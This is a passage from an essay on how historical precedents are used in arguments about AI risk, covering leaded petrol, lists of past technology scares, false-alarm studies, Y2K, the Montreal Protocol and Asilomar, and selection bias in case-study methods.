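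A similar selection affects the quotations in such histories. Writers often repeat Henderson's prediction of slow, unnoticed poisoning because it came true. In 1924 he had also told reporters that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could release enough gas to cause "mania" in people along the street. That seems never to have happened, and writers rarely quote it. An official who heard both warnings at the time could not have known which one to believe.

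### Slow harms in arguments about AI

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses two slow harms, smoking and climate change, as precedents. It traces smoking from 1950s studies that linked it to lung cancer to a 1998 settlement that required tobacco companies to pay more than $200 billion over 25 years. It also describes how ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The report recommends that governments require more openness from AI companies and have outsiders check what they say.

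Lead shows that openness may not be enough, even though the scandals in both histories make concealment look like the central problem. Midgley told the government in 1922 that General Motors had no data, and the product went on sale anyway. The biggest gap was in what anybody had measured, and a rule requiring companies to disclose their findings would not have filled it. Some people who commented on a draft made the fair objection that AI companies publish much more about safety than tobacco or oil companies did, but that may not be enough either.

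The report proposes a system for reporting AI failures that would begin with "a tightly defined set of harms", which officials would widen as they learned more. Starting this way is sensible for keeping out trivial reports, but a similar system in 1924 would have recorded the refinery deaths and missed the slower harm to children. The report also recommends simulating how AI will affect society at scale. This is closer to what lead required, because testing one model at a time can't reveal effects that build up across millions of users.

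In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative risks, which build up slowly. In the accumulative case, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption weaken institutions and make one another worse, until a shock that society would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. People might well blame the collapse on the shock, because it would be easier to date than the harms that came before it.

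Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can replace people in more and more of these roles, these institutions will have less reason to serve them, and people will have less power to insist. This can happen without any AI system rebelling, through replacements that each look like an ordinary improvement in cost or quality. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because many of them depend little on taxes from their citizens and give those citizens little say in government.

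Leaded petrol supports one part of these arguments, because it worked as designed, almost everyone used it, and it still caused enormous harm that people hardly noticed. It is not evidence of how likely gradual disempowerment is. Lead is a single substance, and the case against it eventually rested on measuring it in blood and teeth and comparing the results with children's test scores. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much influence people have lost to AI, although Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing some. It would help to start measuring soon, while some schools, offices and government departments still use little AI. Patterson could use old ice as a record of the world before lead pollution, but there may be no such record of how institutions worked before AI.

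### Whether a slow harm leaves time

One objection is that a slow harm is less worrying because it leaves time to correct course. The history of leaded petrol gives this some support. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead in American petrol fell by half and average blood lead fell by 37%. Correction worked quickly once it began, and other slow harms may have been corrected much earlier and forgotten because they stayed small.

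But the United States wasted much of the time it had. By McFarland and colleagues' figures, people born between 1966 and 1975, the ten years after Patterson's paper, account for about 239 million of the lost IQ points, or 29% of the total. A faster response could have prevented many of those losses, though not all, since old paint and contaminated soil would have remained. The damage to those children was mostly permanent, even after the air became cleaner. When the EPA first proposed a health rule in 1972, its staff had trouble finding scientists who would publicly support it, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009). New Zealand had American evidence and its own research, but still took more than two decades to remove lead from petrol (Wilson and Horrocks, 2008, *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*).

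Children were often protected from lead as a side effect of protecting something else. American petrol lost its lead largely because car makers needed to protect their catalytic converters. Many European countries restricted lead paint between 1909 and the 1930s to protect painters, whose illness was easy to recognise, and children benefited too. The United States did not ban it indoors until 1971. A slow harm that did not also happen to cause a more immediate problem could have lasted longer.

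AI may also leave less time to respond than lead did. The California report compares AI with seat belts, which became a federal requirement nearly a decade after Volvo's first modern design in 1959, and argues that society has only a fraction of that time for AI. Lead did not take away anyone's right to vote, sue or pass laws, and Americans eventually used those powers against it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment, people would lose such powers as the harm grew, so waiting for clearer evidence would leave them less able to act on it.

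## Lists of feared technologies that proved safe

Lists of inventions that people feared for no good reason are among the most popular precedents in arguments about AI. The argument is that people once feared trains, electricity, radio and novels, and those fears proved wrong, so fears about AI are probably wrong too. Leaded petrol does not belong on such lists, because people had good reason to fear it.

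In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. As evidence, he cited Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper clippings of such alarms. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, praised the same website in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He recalled claims that electricity would kill everyone and that train passengers wouldn't be able to breathe above 50 kilometres an hour. In May 2026, he said there was "nothing qualitatively different" about AI compared with earlier technological revolutions (Axios, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026).

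That month, the columnist Michael McKenna made a broader version of the argument in The Washington Times (2026). His list includes farming, iron, weapons, steam engines, vaccines and computers. He says that people worried about each of them as they now worry about AI, and that each "made life better for all of us". In November, *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott, 2026), a commentary for the Cato Institute, also presented history as reassuring.

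Andreessen is more careful than McKenna. He concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. He argues separately that AI has no goals of its own because it isn't alive. He uses the list mainly to explain why people are frightened, while McKenna relies on it to show that AI will turn out well.

### How a technology gets onto the list

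McKenna states the main objection himself. If these inventions had not improved life, he writes, "they would not have been adopted". That would make his list a pure case of survivorship bias. (The claim is also false, since people adopted leaded petrol, asbestos and cigarettes.)

When a fear comes true, people stop calling it a panic. The factory inspector who warned about asbestos in 1898 appears in histories of public health, not in collections of old technology scares. The AI researcher Andrew Ng praised Pessimists Archive for documenting alarm over "many beneficial innovations", and the archive does select technologies that proved beneficial. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, in notes on Andreessen's essay, asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, where those people were in the archive.

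The list also leaves out technologies that people gave up because they were too dangerous. In an interview with The Hub (2023), LeCun named nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for a nuclear-powered spacecraft. He used them to argue that people will not build AI if they can't make it safe. That may be too hopeful, but both are good examples of what the list omits. Someone who objected to a nuclear car in 1958 was probably right, and people don't mock the objection today because nuclear cars never came into use.

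### What people were afraid of

Whether a fear proved wrong depends on what people feared. Anyone who feared that electricity would kill everyone was wrong, but it did kill some people. In October 1889 a telegraph lineman named John Feeks died in the overhead wires of Manhattan in front of a crowd, and the city soon began cutting down dangerous wires. A newspaper clipping from that month about the dangers of electricity could be listed as either a panic or a useful warning.

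algon33, in *the doomers were right*, a 2025 blog post, argues that many mocked fears came true on their own terms. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did reduce people's ability to recite long poems. Some of the post's other examples are much weaker, such as its claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. But it is right that a later generation may shrug at a loss that the people who warned of it cared about a great deal.

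A fear can also be justified even if it doesn't stop the technology. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* recounts how the British government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, skilled textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The machines spread, and living standards eventually rose enormously, but for roughly three decades before the 1840s wages lagged while profits grew. The Luddites were right about their own prospects. Their defeat is evidence that opposition to AI may fail, but it doesn't show that AI will be harmless.

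Few of the fears on these lists were about the end of the world. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds no fear of technological doom in the early Industrial Revolution, from about the 1770s. Benjamin Franklin saw that balloons would change warfare, but he hoped they might persuade rulers to give up war. If this is right, people have not predicted catastrophe from every major technology, and the fear that passengers couldn't breathe on trains is a poor precedent for fears of extinction.

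In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) lists failed predictions of catastrophe, most of them about war. In 1979, for example, Hans Morgenthau, a prominent scholar of international relations, declared that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. Mueller compares these predictions with the claim that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. The failures are strong evidence against people who were certain of disaster, but much weaker evidence against someone who says 10%. If ten earlier dangers had each carried an independent 10% risk, the chance of getting through all of them would have been 0.9^10, or about 35%.

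### If most alarms are false

A defender of the argument can accept that the list is biased and still say that most fears about technology have been wrong. A biased sample doesn't show that the base rate of false alarms is low. It may well be high, because issuing a warning takes little effort and newspapers tend to print alarming stories.

Measuring how often feared technologies prove safe would require a record of fears voiced before anyone knew the results. A researcher could collect every warning about a new technology in certain newspapers and scientific journals from, say, 1900, 1930 and 1960. The researcher would note who gave each warning, what harm they predicted, how bad it would be and by when, and only then look up what happened. The record would also have to include whether anybody took precautions. Counting warnings from a technology's own developers separately would help, because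 they may be right more or less often than letters to the editor. Nobody seems to have done this on a large scale.

Even a high rate of false warnings might not be very reassuring. If 19 in 20 warnings are false, a new one still has a 5% chance of being right. That would hardly matter for a warning about novels, but a 5% chance of human extinction would be an enormous risk.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

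The closest thing to a count of feared technologies that proved safe covers health and the environment. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm and judged only four to be genuine false alarms. They found the cases by searching for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and by interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a few books by critics of regulation.

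Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, give the criteria. To count as a genuine false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators must have acted against a suspected risk, and later science must have shown with at least "high confidence" (a probability of 67% or more) that the risk did not exist. The 88 cases came out like this:

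| Verdict | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence of a hazard and of people or nature being exposed to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Uncertain or disputed evidence | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Somebody raised an alarm but regulators did not act | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics had dismissed one danger and overlooked others | Nuclear power |
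| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Acting against one risk could create another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Met both conditions | Saccharin |

The other three genuine false alarms were the American reluctance to approve irradiated food, a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, and the swine flu vaccinations of 1976. In January of that year twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the deadly flu of 1918, and one died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated before the government stopped the programme because of reports linking the vaccine to a rare nerve disease, and the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner think that even in hindsight the decision to vaccinate was not obviously wrong, given what scientists knew and how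 many people might have died.

The main criticism is that the reviewers favoured precaution. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, calls the project an excellent idea but objects that it labels highly uncertain risks as real. The reviewers sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or took disputed statistical links as proof of cause. Such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the review found so few false alarms. The entry on monosodium glutamate seems to support Cox, since the review counts this flavour enhancer as a real risk although the FDA regards it as generally safe.

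The standard of proof is also lopsided, because a case needed strong evidence of safety to count as a false alarm and usually went into the undecided group if that evidence was missing. Some of those classifications will change. In 2024 a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, so that fear looks much more like a mistake than it did when the chapter appeared in 2013.

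Hansen and Tickner admit that their judgements were partly subjective, and they printed the whole list so that others could redo the work. The proportion of mistaken fears depends heavily on which cases are counted. By their verdicts, four of the 88 cases (4.5%) were mistaken fears that governments acted on. But people who cite old panics about trains mean any mistaken fear, whether or not a government acted on it. Counting every unregulated and undecided case as a mistaken fear would raise the total to 47, or 53%. That is too many, because the unregulated group includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women.

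None of these percentages is the base rate of false alarms, because all 88 cases were included in the review because critics had called them needless scares. The review is good evidence that writers who set out to list needless scares included a great many that weren't clearly needless, among them the destruction of the ozone layer. Hansen and Tickner go too far when they conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers, since they had no comparable count of either.

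They wrote the chapter to fill a gap in the first *Late lessons* volume, which covered only warnings that people had ignored. Its editors had invited industry representatives to suggest false alarms but received no suitable examples. Someone who read only that volume could conclude that warnings are nearly always right, which is the same mistake as concluding from Pessimists Archive that they are nearly always wrong.

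### Bacon and the credit for prevention

Nitrites are an example of how successful prevention can come to look like a false alarm. They protect cured meat against botulism, but in the 1970s scientists found that they can form chemicals that cause cancer. Regulators decided against a ban. In 1978 they told American producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of these chemicals. Two critics later called the affair one of the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times".

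The critics could still be right that few people would have got cancer from bacon. But clean bacon after 1978 can't show that, because one would expect it whether the danger was trivial or the remedy worked.

### The year 2000 problem

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the Year 2000 computer problem. Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved memory by storing years as two digits, so that 65 meant 1965. After December 31, 1999, such a program might take 00 to mean 1900 and calculate that someone born in 1965 was minus 65 years old. Forecasts ranged from wrong bills to long power cuts. The US Commerce Department estimated that the country spent about $100 billion on repairs, and estimates of worldwide spending ran from $300 billion to $600 billion.

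The year 2000 computer fault was real, although very little went wrong at midnight on 1 January and many people decided that consultants had invented the problem to make money. Cash registers at a Michigan grocery shop kept crashing when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000, and the owners sued the supplier in 1997. Some failures also appeared after the first night. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women from January 2000, and more than 150 of them were wrongly told that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff didn't discover the error until May.

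Computers that had been fixed for Y2K would have kept working whether the danger was exaggerated or the repairs succeeded. The two explanations differ on what would happen to computers that nobody had fixed, so it makes sense to look at countries and firms that did little. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, yet they had no more trouble. An estimated 1.5 million small American businesses had done nothing. On January 3, 2000, the first working day of the year, the government agency that helps such businesses received about 40 calls about computer problems, roughly the usual number. In 2005 the Australian economist John Quiggin used comparisons like these to argue that much of the repair work had been unnecessary, and that most organisations could have waited to see what broke.

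Organisations with the most to fear generally spent the most, so the comparison does not settle the matter. A bank with 30-year-old programs written by its own staff had much more to repair than a florist with a new computer. Suppose 2% of old systems would have failed without repairs, compared with 0.1% of new ones. If repairs cut the failure rate of the old systems to 0.1%, the two groups would have the same failure rate on January 1, even though the repairs had prevented 19 of every 20 failures in the old systems.

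Countries that spent little also benefited from other countries' spending. An Italian company using American software could install the version its supplier had already corrected for American customers. Those who started late had better tools and knew from others' experience which equipment was likely to fail. Russia also depended less on computers.

The comparison is still strong evidence against the most extreme forecasts. If leaving computers unrepaired had been enough to cut off power and water, some of the countries that prepared least should have had blackouts. The comparison also suggests that small firms with ordinary office software were right not to spend much. It is little help in judging whether the large banks, telephone companies and government departments got good value, because hardly any of them left their main systems unrepaired.

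For those organisations, the best evidence comes from tests before the new year, when many of them set the clock forward on a copy of a system to see what failed. A bank that kept the results could show which faults it had found, what each would have done to its customers and how long each would have taken to fix after the new year. Comparing those losses with the cost of the repairs would be much more informative than arguing over how little went wrong on the night.

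AI developers can collect the same kind of evidence by running a model in a simulation with and without a safeguard and recording the difference. If the next ten years pass without an AI catastrophe, people will argue over whether the danger was ever real, and these records would help answer that question. They would be less useful for the largest dangers, because nobody can run such a test on a whole society.

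## The Montreal Protocol, Asilomar and the study of successes alone

Lists of false alarms consist of technologies that turned out well. People who think governments or scientists can control a dangerous technology also choose their precedents by outcome, and they often cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and a meeting of biologists at Asilomar, California, in 1975. Studying such successes closely can reveal a good deal about how they came about. It can't show whether the features they share made the difference, just as studying the ten fast-growing companies couldn't show whether having stubborn founders helped them grow.

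### The ozone treaty and the DNA meeting

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning badly every spring. Two years later, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by about 1999. Later amendments turned the cut into a nearly complete ban. Every country eventually joined, production fell by about 99%, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by around 2040.

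The biologists at Asilomar were worried about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a harmless bacterium might acquire a gene for antibiotic resistance. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and several colleagues published a letter asking other scientists to hold off on certain experiments, and most did. At Asilomar the following February, about 140 people, nearly all of them life scientists, agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to the danger, and that the riskiest experiments should wait. Their recommendations became the core of the rules that the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued in June 1976.

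Writers on AI conclude from the Montreal Protocol that an early scientific warning and industry support can produce an effective agreement. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, backed international limits a year before the treaty. Writers also conclude from Asilomar that researchers can restrain themselves. In 2017 AI researchers met at the same conference centre to draw up principles for their own field.

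According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, self-restraint was only a small part of what happened with recombinant DNA. On the evening the federal rules came out, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on experiments at Harvard and MIT. A local board then met twice a week through the autumn, facing a complete ban if it could not agree on rules. It demanded regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements, and the city passed an ordinance in February 1977.

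In this telling, public involvement built the trust that helped Cambridge become a centre of the biotechnology industry. This cause, too, is inferred from a success. Several other cities held similar debates, including San Diego, which also became a biotechnology centre, and Bloomington, Indiana, which did not become a comparable one.

### Weak unions and fast growth

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how a pattern among successes can disappear when one adds the other cases. To explain why a few developing countries had grown so quickly, political scientists usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. They noticed that all five governments had kept tight control over workers, and several concluded that weak unions help an economy grow, for example by attracting foreign investors or keeping skilled labour cheap.

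Geddes scored each developing country on labour repression. A score of 1 meant free unions and fairly frequent legal strikes, while 4 meant that unions were illegal or completely under government control, that strikes were nearly impossible, or that violence against workers was very severe. She then compared the scores with the growth of income per person from 1960 to 1982. She left out communist countries, rich oil exporters, very small countries and those with long civil wars, because the theory did not apply to them or because something else would have strongly affected their growth.

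| Countries compared | Share of the variation in growth that repression scores account for |
|---|---|
| Seven in East Asia | 56% |
| The wider set of developing countries | 7%, with slightly slower growth where repression was higher |
| Only those at least as advanced as South Korea | 1% |

Slow-growing countries had repressed their unions just as often as fast-growing ones. Studying East Asia had much the same effect as choosing successes, though specialists in the region had not intended this. Income per person there grew by an average of 5.2% a year, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa.

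Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, are not entirely convinced by Geddes's test. Its comparison of more advanced countries seems to leave out Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines, although part of the theory concerned poorer countries that were starting to export manufactured goods. Collier and Mahoney also think that powerful labour movements had contributed to economic crises in Chile, Argentina and Uruguay before governments cracked down, so slow growth in those countries may fit the theory. They would expect a substantial positive correlation if the three Asian countries were added and the three South American ones reclassified. They may be right, but it is easy to rescue almost any theory by reclassifying countries after seeing that they count against it. Geddes claims only that the simple version of the pattern disappears in a more representative sample, and she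 says that her test can't rule out a more complicated one.

Collier and Mahoney also point out that comparing successes only with one another usually makes a real cause look weaker than it is. Suppose that industry support and public pressure both help treaties succeed. A treaty without industry support will then get into a collection of successes only if something else, such as unusually strong public pressure, made up for the lack. Within the collection, treaties without industry support will therefore seem to have done nearly as well as those with it. In an invented example, Collier and Mahoney keep only the cases with high scores on the outcome, and the estimated effect of the cause falls from 0.77 to 0.18. A study of successes can therefore overstate the importance of features that all the cases share and understate the importance of those on which they differ.

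### Filling in the failures

A study of whether early scientific warnings help needs to include attempts at governance with and without such a warning, and both successes and failures. Here an attempt counts as a success if, 20 years later, most of the countries or people it was aimed at were following the limits or rules it proposed.

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists had warned of the danger | Montreal Protocol (1987), Asilomar (1975) | Baruch Plan (1946), Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Kyoto Protocol (1997) |
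| No prominent scientific warning | Chicago Convention on civil aviation (1944) | Hague declaration on poison gas (1899) |

Studying only successes leaves the table's right-hand column, which holds the failures, empty. The people who looked only at shuttle flights with damaged O-rings left a similar gap, because they omitted the flights without damage. Studying only Montreal and Asilomar fills just one of the table's four cells.

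A researcher who started from a list of treaties in force would miss the Baruch Plan, a United States proposal for international control of atomic energy. Physicists had warned of a nuclear arms race before the plan was proposed. Under it, no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the system was working, while the Soviet Union wanted bombs banned first. In December 1946 ten members of a United Nations commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan was never adopted, and 20 years later five countries had nuclear weapons.

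The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. Some 5,000 American scientists had petitioned President Johnson about chemical and biological weapons in 1967. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, as President Yeltsin admitted in 1992. The Kyoto Protocol required rich countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below the 1990 level by 2008–12. The United States never ratified it, and by 2017 the world was emitting roughly 50% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than in 1997.

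The bottom row includes the Chicago Convention and the Hague declaration. Governments drew up the convention because international flights needed common rules, not because scientists had raised an alarm. Most of the world's international airlines were following those rules by 1964, although the Soviet Union did not join until 1970. The Hague declaration came out of a peace conference of diplomats and military officers. Countries that joined promised not to fire shells whose only purpose was to spread poison gas, and all the main European powers had joined by 1907. From 1915 both sides in the First World War used gas on a large scale.

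Several of these verdicts depend on the rule used to judge success. Judged after ten years instead of 20, the Hague declaration would have counted as a success. Kyoto looks better if the test is whether the countries that stayed in met their targets. As a group they did, helped by the collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc. The Biological Weapons Convention looks better if its purpose was to prevent the use of biological weapons in war. Asilomar counts as a success because researchers largely followed its guidelines, but the experiments turned out to be much less dangerous than people had feared, so the guidelines may not have prevented any harm.

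If one accepts the table's verdicts, an early scientific warning isn't enough for success, because three attempts failed despite having one. Nor is it necessary, because the Chicago Convention succeeded without one. Two of the five attempts with a warning succeeded, as did one of the two without, but the cases were chosen to cover each combination of warning and outcome, so these proportions can't show whether warnings help.

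Suppose someone had a full list of 100 attempts. Scientists gave a warning before 90 of them, and the success rate was one in five with or without a warning. There would be 18 successes with a warning and 2 without. A researcher who looked only at the 20 successes would find that 90% of them followed a scientific warning, which would seem like strong evidence that warnings help, even though they made no difference.

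Industry support isn't essential for every kind of rule, although it does distinguish the limits on CFCs, which DuPont backed, from Kyoto, which most coal and oil companies opposed. The American government got lead out of petrol even though Ethyl and DuPont went to court to stop it.

Some writers on AI do compare a success with a failure. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, contrast the Baruch Plan with the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and argue that agreement became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. This comparison is better than looking at the treaty alone, but the two proposals came 22 years apart and asked for very different things. The treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, which may explain its acceptance as well as the threat of mutual destruction does.

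### Conditions that every success must meet

Political scientists who study small numbers of cases have a good reply to some of this criticism. Dion (1998), in *Evidence and Inference in the Comparative Case Study*, points out that successes are the right cases for testing whether a condition is necessary for success. If no treaty can succeed without industry support, every successful treaty must have had it. Failures are irrelevant to this claim, because a treaty can have industry support and still fail for another reason.

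Another of Geddes's re-analyses shows how much depends on the claim. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and argued that foreign military pressure helped to bring them about. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with roughly the social structure that Skocpol had described. She found seven serious military defeats that no revolution followed within 20 years, one that a revolution did follow, and two revolutions without a recent defeat. The seven defeats count heavily against the claim that military pressure leads to revolution. But if the claim is that revolutions can't happen without such pressure, Dion notes, only the two revolutions without a defeat matter. (Collier and Mahoney add that Skocpol had limited the argument to countries without a colonial past, which excludes all of Geddes's cases.)

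Testing a necessary condition may take only a few cases. Dion imagines a researcher who thinks a condition is equally likely to be necessary or to be present half the time by coincidence. Finding the condition in one success raises the probability that it is necessary from 50% to 67%. Finding it in four successes in a row raises the probability to 94%, and in five to 97%.

The result is very different when the condition is common anyway. If it would be present 90% of the time by coincidence, five successes raise the probability that it is necessary to only 63%, and it takes 28 in a row to pass 95%. (Dion's table gives 29.) Early scientific warnings are probably this common, since some scientist has warned about nearly every technology that governments have tried to control. Finding a warning before each of five successful treaties would therefore be weak evidence that a warning is necessary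 for success.

How a researcher finds the successes also matters. Dion warns against finding them by reading about the supposed condition, and Skocpol may have done this to some extent. She came to the French case through work on political development in western Europe. Crises of the state feature heavily in the literature on that subject, and they were part of her explanation. The same problem can easily arise with Asilomar, which is famous as an example of self-restraint. Someone who looks for well-governed technologies by reading about scientists who held back will find that scientists held back in every case.

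Even strong evidence that a condition is necessary for success doesn't show how likely success is once the condition is met. If an AI treaty could not work without the support of the leading companies, its advocates would have to win that support, but the treaty's chances afterwards might be 5% or 95%. Estimating those chances would require looking at treaties that had such support and failed.

### Following one case step by step

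A researcher can also look for causes inside a single case, a method that George and Bennett (2005), in *Case Studies and Theory Development*, call process tracing. The researcher uses histories, archives and interviews to check whether the steps a theory implies happened, and in the right order. Bennett and Elman (2006), in *Qualitative Research*, argue that the usual objection to choosing successes doesn't apply in the same way here, because the evidence is a chain of events rather than a correlation between cases. A single document can sometimes support one explanation and rule out several others.

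The order of events around the Montreal Protocol shows what this method can add. If industry support helped produce the treaty, it should have come first, and limited support did. In September 1986, after years of opposing further regulation, DuPont said it would accept a limit on worldwide CFC emissions. But in early March 1988, six months after the signing, the company was still telling senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. It promised to stop making CFCs only later that month, after a panel of scientists reported that ozone was thinning well beyond Antarctica. DuPont's support for a limit may therefore help explain the modest treaty of 1987, but its support for a complete phase-out came too late to do so.

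Governments agreed to the first cuts in CFCs on the basis of a theory and computer models. The negotiators set the ozone hole aside because its cause was not yet known for certain. Results from research flights over Antarctica, which pointed strongly to chlorine, came out about two weeks after the signing. The popular version of the story also gets this order wrong, because it has scientists proving that CFCs caused the hole before governments acted. The protocol is therefore a precedent for agreeing to a treaty on AI before there is proof of harm.

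Collier and Mahoney argue that this kind of close study can't correct selection bias. Bennett and Elman cite later work by Collier and others for the view that process tracing isn't subject to it. The two positions are compatible if they concern different questions. Process tracing can show that DuPont's change of mind mattered in 1987, even if the case was chosen because it was a success. Finding out how much such a change usually matters requires studying other cases.

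For example, in May 1997, seven months before the Kyoto meeting, the head of BP publicly accepted that there was reason to act on climate change. Someone who had studied only the ozone treaty might have found this very hopeful. But BP produced a much smaller share of the world's oil than DuPont did of its CFCs, and substitutes for oil were much harder to find, which may be why BP's statement made less difference. A researcher would be unlikely to check market share or substitutes without a failed case for comparison.

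Collier and Mahoney describe a related danger. Researchers who study extreme cases in depth are good at finding unusual combinations of causes, but may wrongly assume that the same causes operate everywhere. Bennett and Elman, who defend such research, concede that someone who generalises from a few badly chosen cases may even conclude that a cause promotes an outcome that it actually hinders.

Adding failures does not solve every problem. Seawright writes in *Beyond Mill* that other researchers have disputed Geddes's criticism and that specialists in qualitative methods no longer give it much attention. More recently, critics have argued that comparing a handful of cases requires implausible assumptions and that statistical methods do better. The choice of cases still matters a great deal in such comparisons. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) tested selection rules on simulated data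 and found some far more reliable than others.

### Six attempts at self-restraint

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021) assembles cases with AI in mind and includes failures. It covers attempts by scientists or companies to limit a danger largely without the government. A research fellow collected 20 leads from web searches, books and colleagues, spent an hour or two on each, and then scored them on how far private groups had led the effort, whether the danger threatened outsiders, and whether it involved a technology. Choosing cases by these criteria is much better than picking famous triumphs, because the criteria concern similarity to AI rather than success.

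Six cases made the final list. The fellow judged two of them the most successful: Asilomar, and the attempt by Leo Szilard and other physicists in 1939–40 to keep fission research from Germany. The other four concerned biology journals, companies that make DNA to order, synthetic biologists and nanotechnology, and at least two of these efforts failed. The fellow dropped a seventh case, from aviation, because there was too little information about it to be found. Gisselquist notes in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that political scientists often admit to choosing their cases for largely practical reasons.

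The study lists five things that seem to make self-governance more likely: a visible danger, a threat of government regulation, a small field, support from journals or large customers, and support from well-known scientists. But self-governance occurred in all six cases, even where it achieved little, so on the question of what makes scientists or companies try, this is a study of successes alone. To answer that question, it would also need technologies whose developers made no such attempt. The lie detector might be one, since its inventor, a police officer named John Larson, was eager to use it in 1921, according to *Issues in Science and Technology*. By 1983 private employers and others outside the federal government were giving job applicants more than a million tests a year, although there was little evidence that the tests worked.

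The six cases are more useful for asking which attempts succeed, but the verdict on Szilard is doubtful. Physicists eventually withheld some papers, including a measurement suggesting that graphite would work in a reactor. This appears to have worked against Germany, where physicists gave up on graphite after a misleading result of their own. But Issues in Science and Technology reports that Soviet physicists noticed how few papers on fission were appearing, took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed their government harder to act. If this makes the effort a failure, Asilomar is the only clear success left.

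The fellow was cautious about causes, but still suggested that people worried about advanced AI should do more to connect it with current problems such as data privacy and biased algorithms, because self-governance had worked where a danger was already prominent. One reader objected that the cases suggest at most that it helps if people take a danger seriously, not that talking about smaller problems is the best way to make them do so. Szilard feared a Nazi atomic bomb and the biologists at Asilomar feared new diseases, so if anything these cases favour talking about the extreme dangers directly. The objection seems right, though two cases are weak evidence for either approach.

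Another reader proposed turning the ratings into numbers and testing whether any of the five factors was associated with success. With only six cases, this could not have settled much. Even if a factor had been present in both successes and absent from the other four cases, a match that good would occur by chance about 7% of the time (one in 15), which is above the usual 5% threshold.

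## Building a sample of technologies instead of picking cases

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, made a larger attempt to collect technology precedents systematically. Starting in 2015, it tried to find out how often technological progress jumps suddenly. People disagree about whether AI will reach human-level ability gradually or all at once, and a base rate from other technologies would give them a starting point.

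### Jumps measured in years

The researchers gathered about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have progressed abruptly by asking on Facebook and Quora, searching Google for images of graphs showing abrupt change, and offering a bounty, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The bounty was $50 to $500 for a strong example, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. The researchers then looked for trends with historical data, such as the height of the tallest building or the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. They left about 50 suggestions unfinished or unexamined, and dropped many for lack of data.

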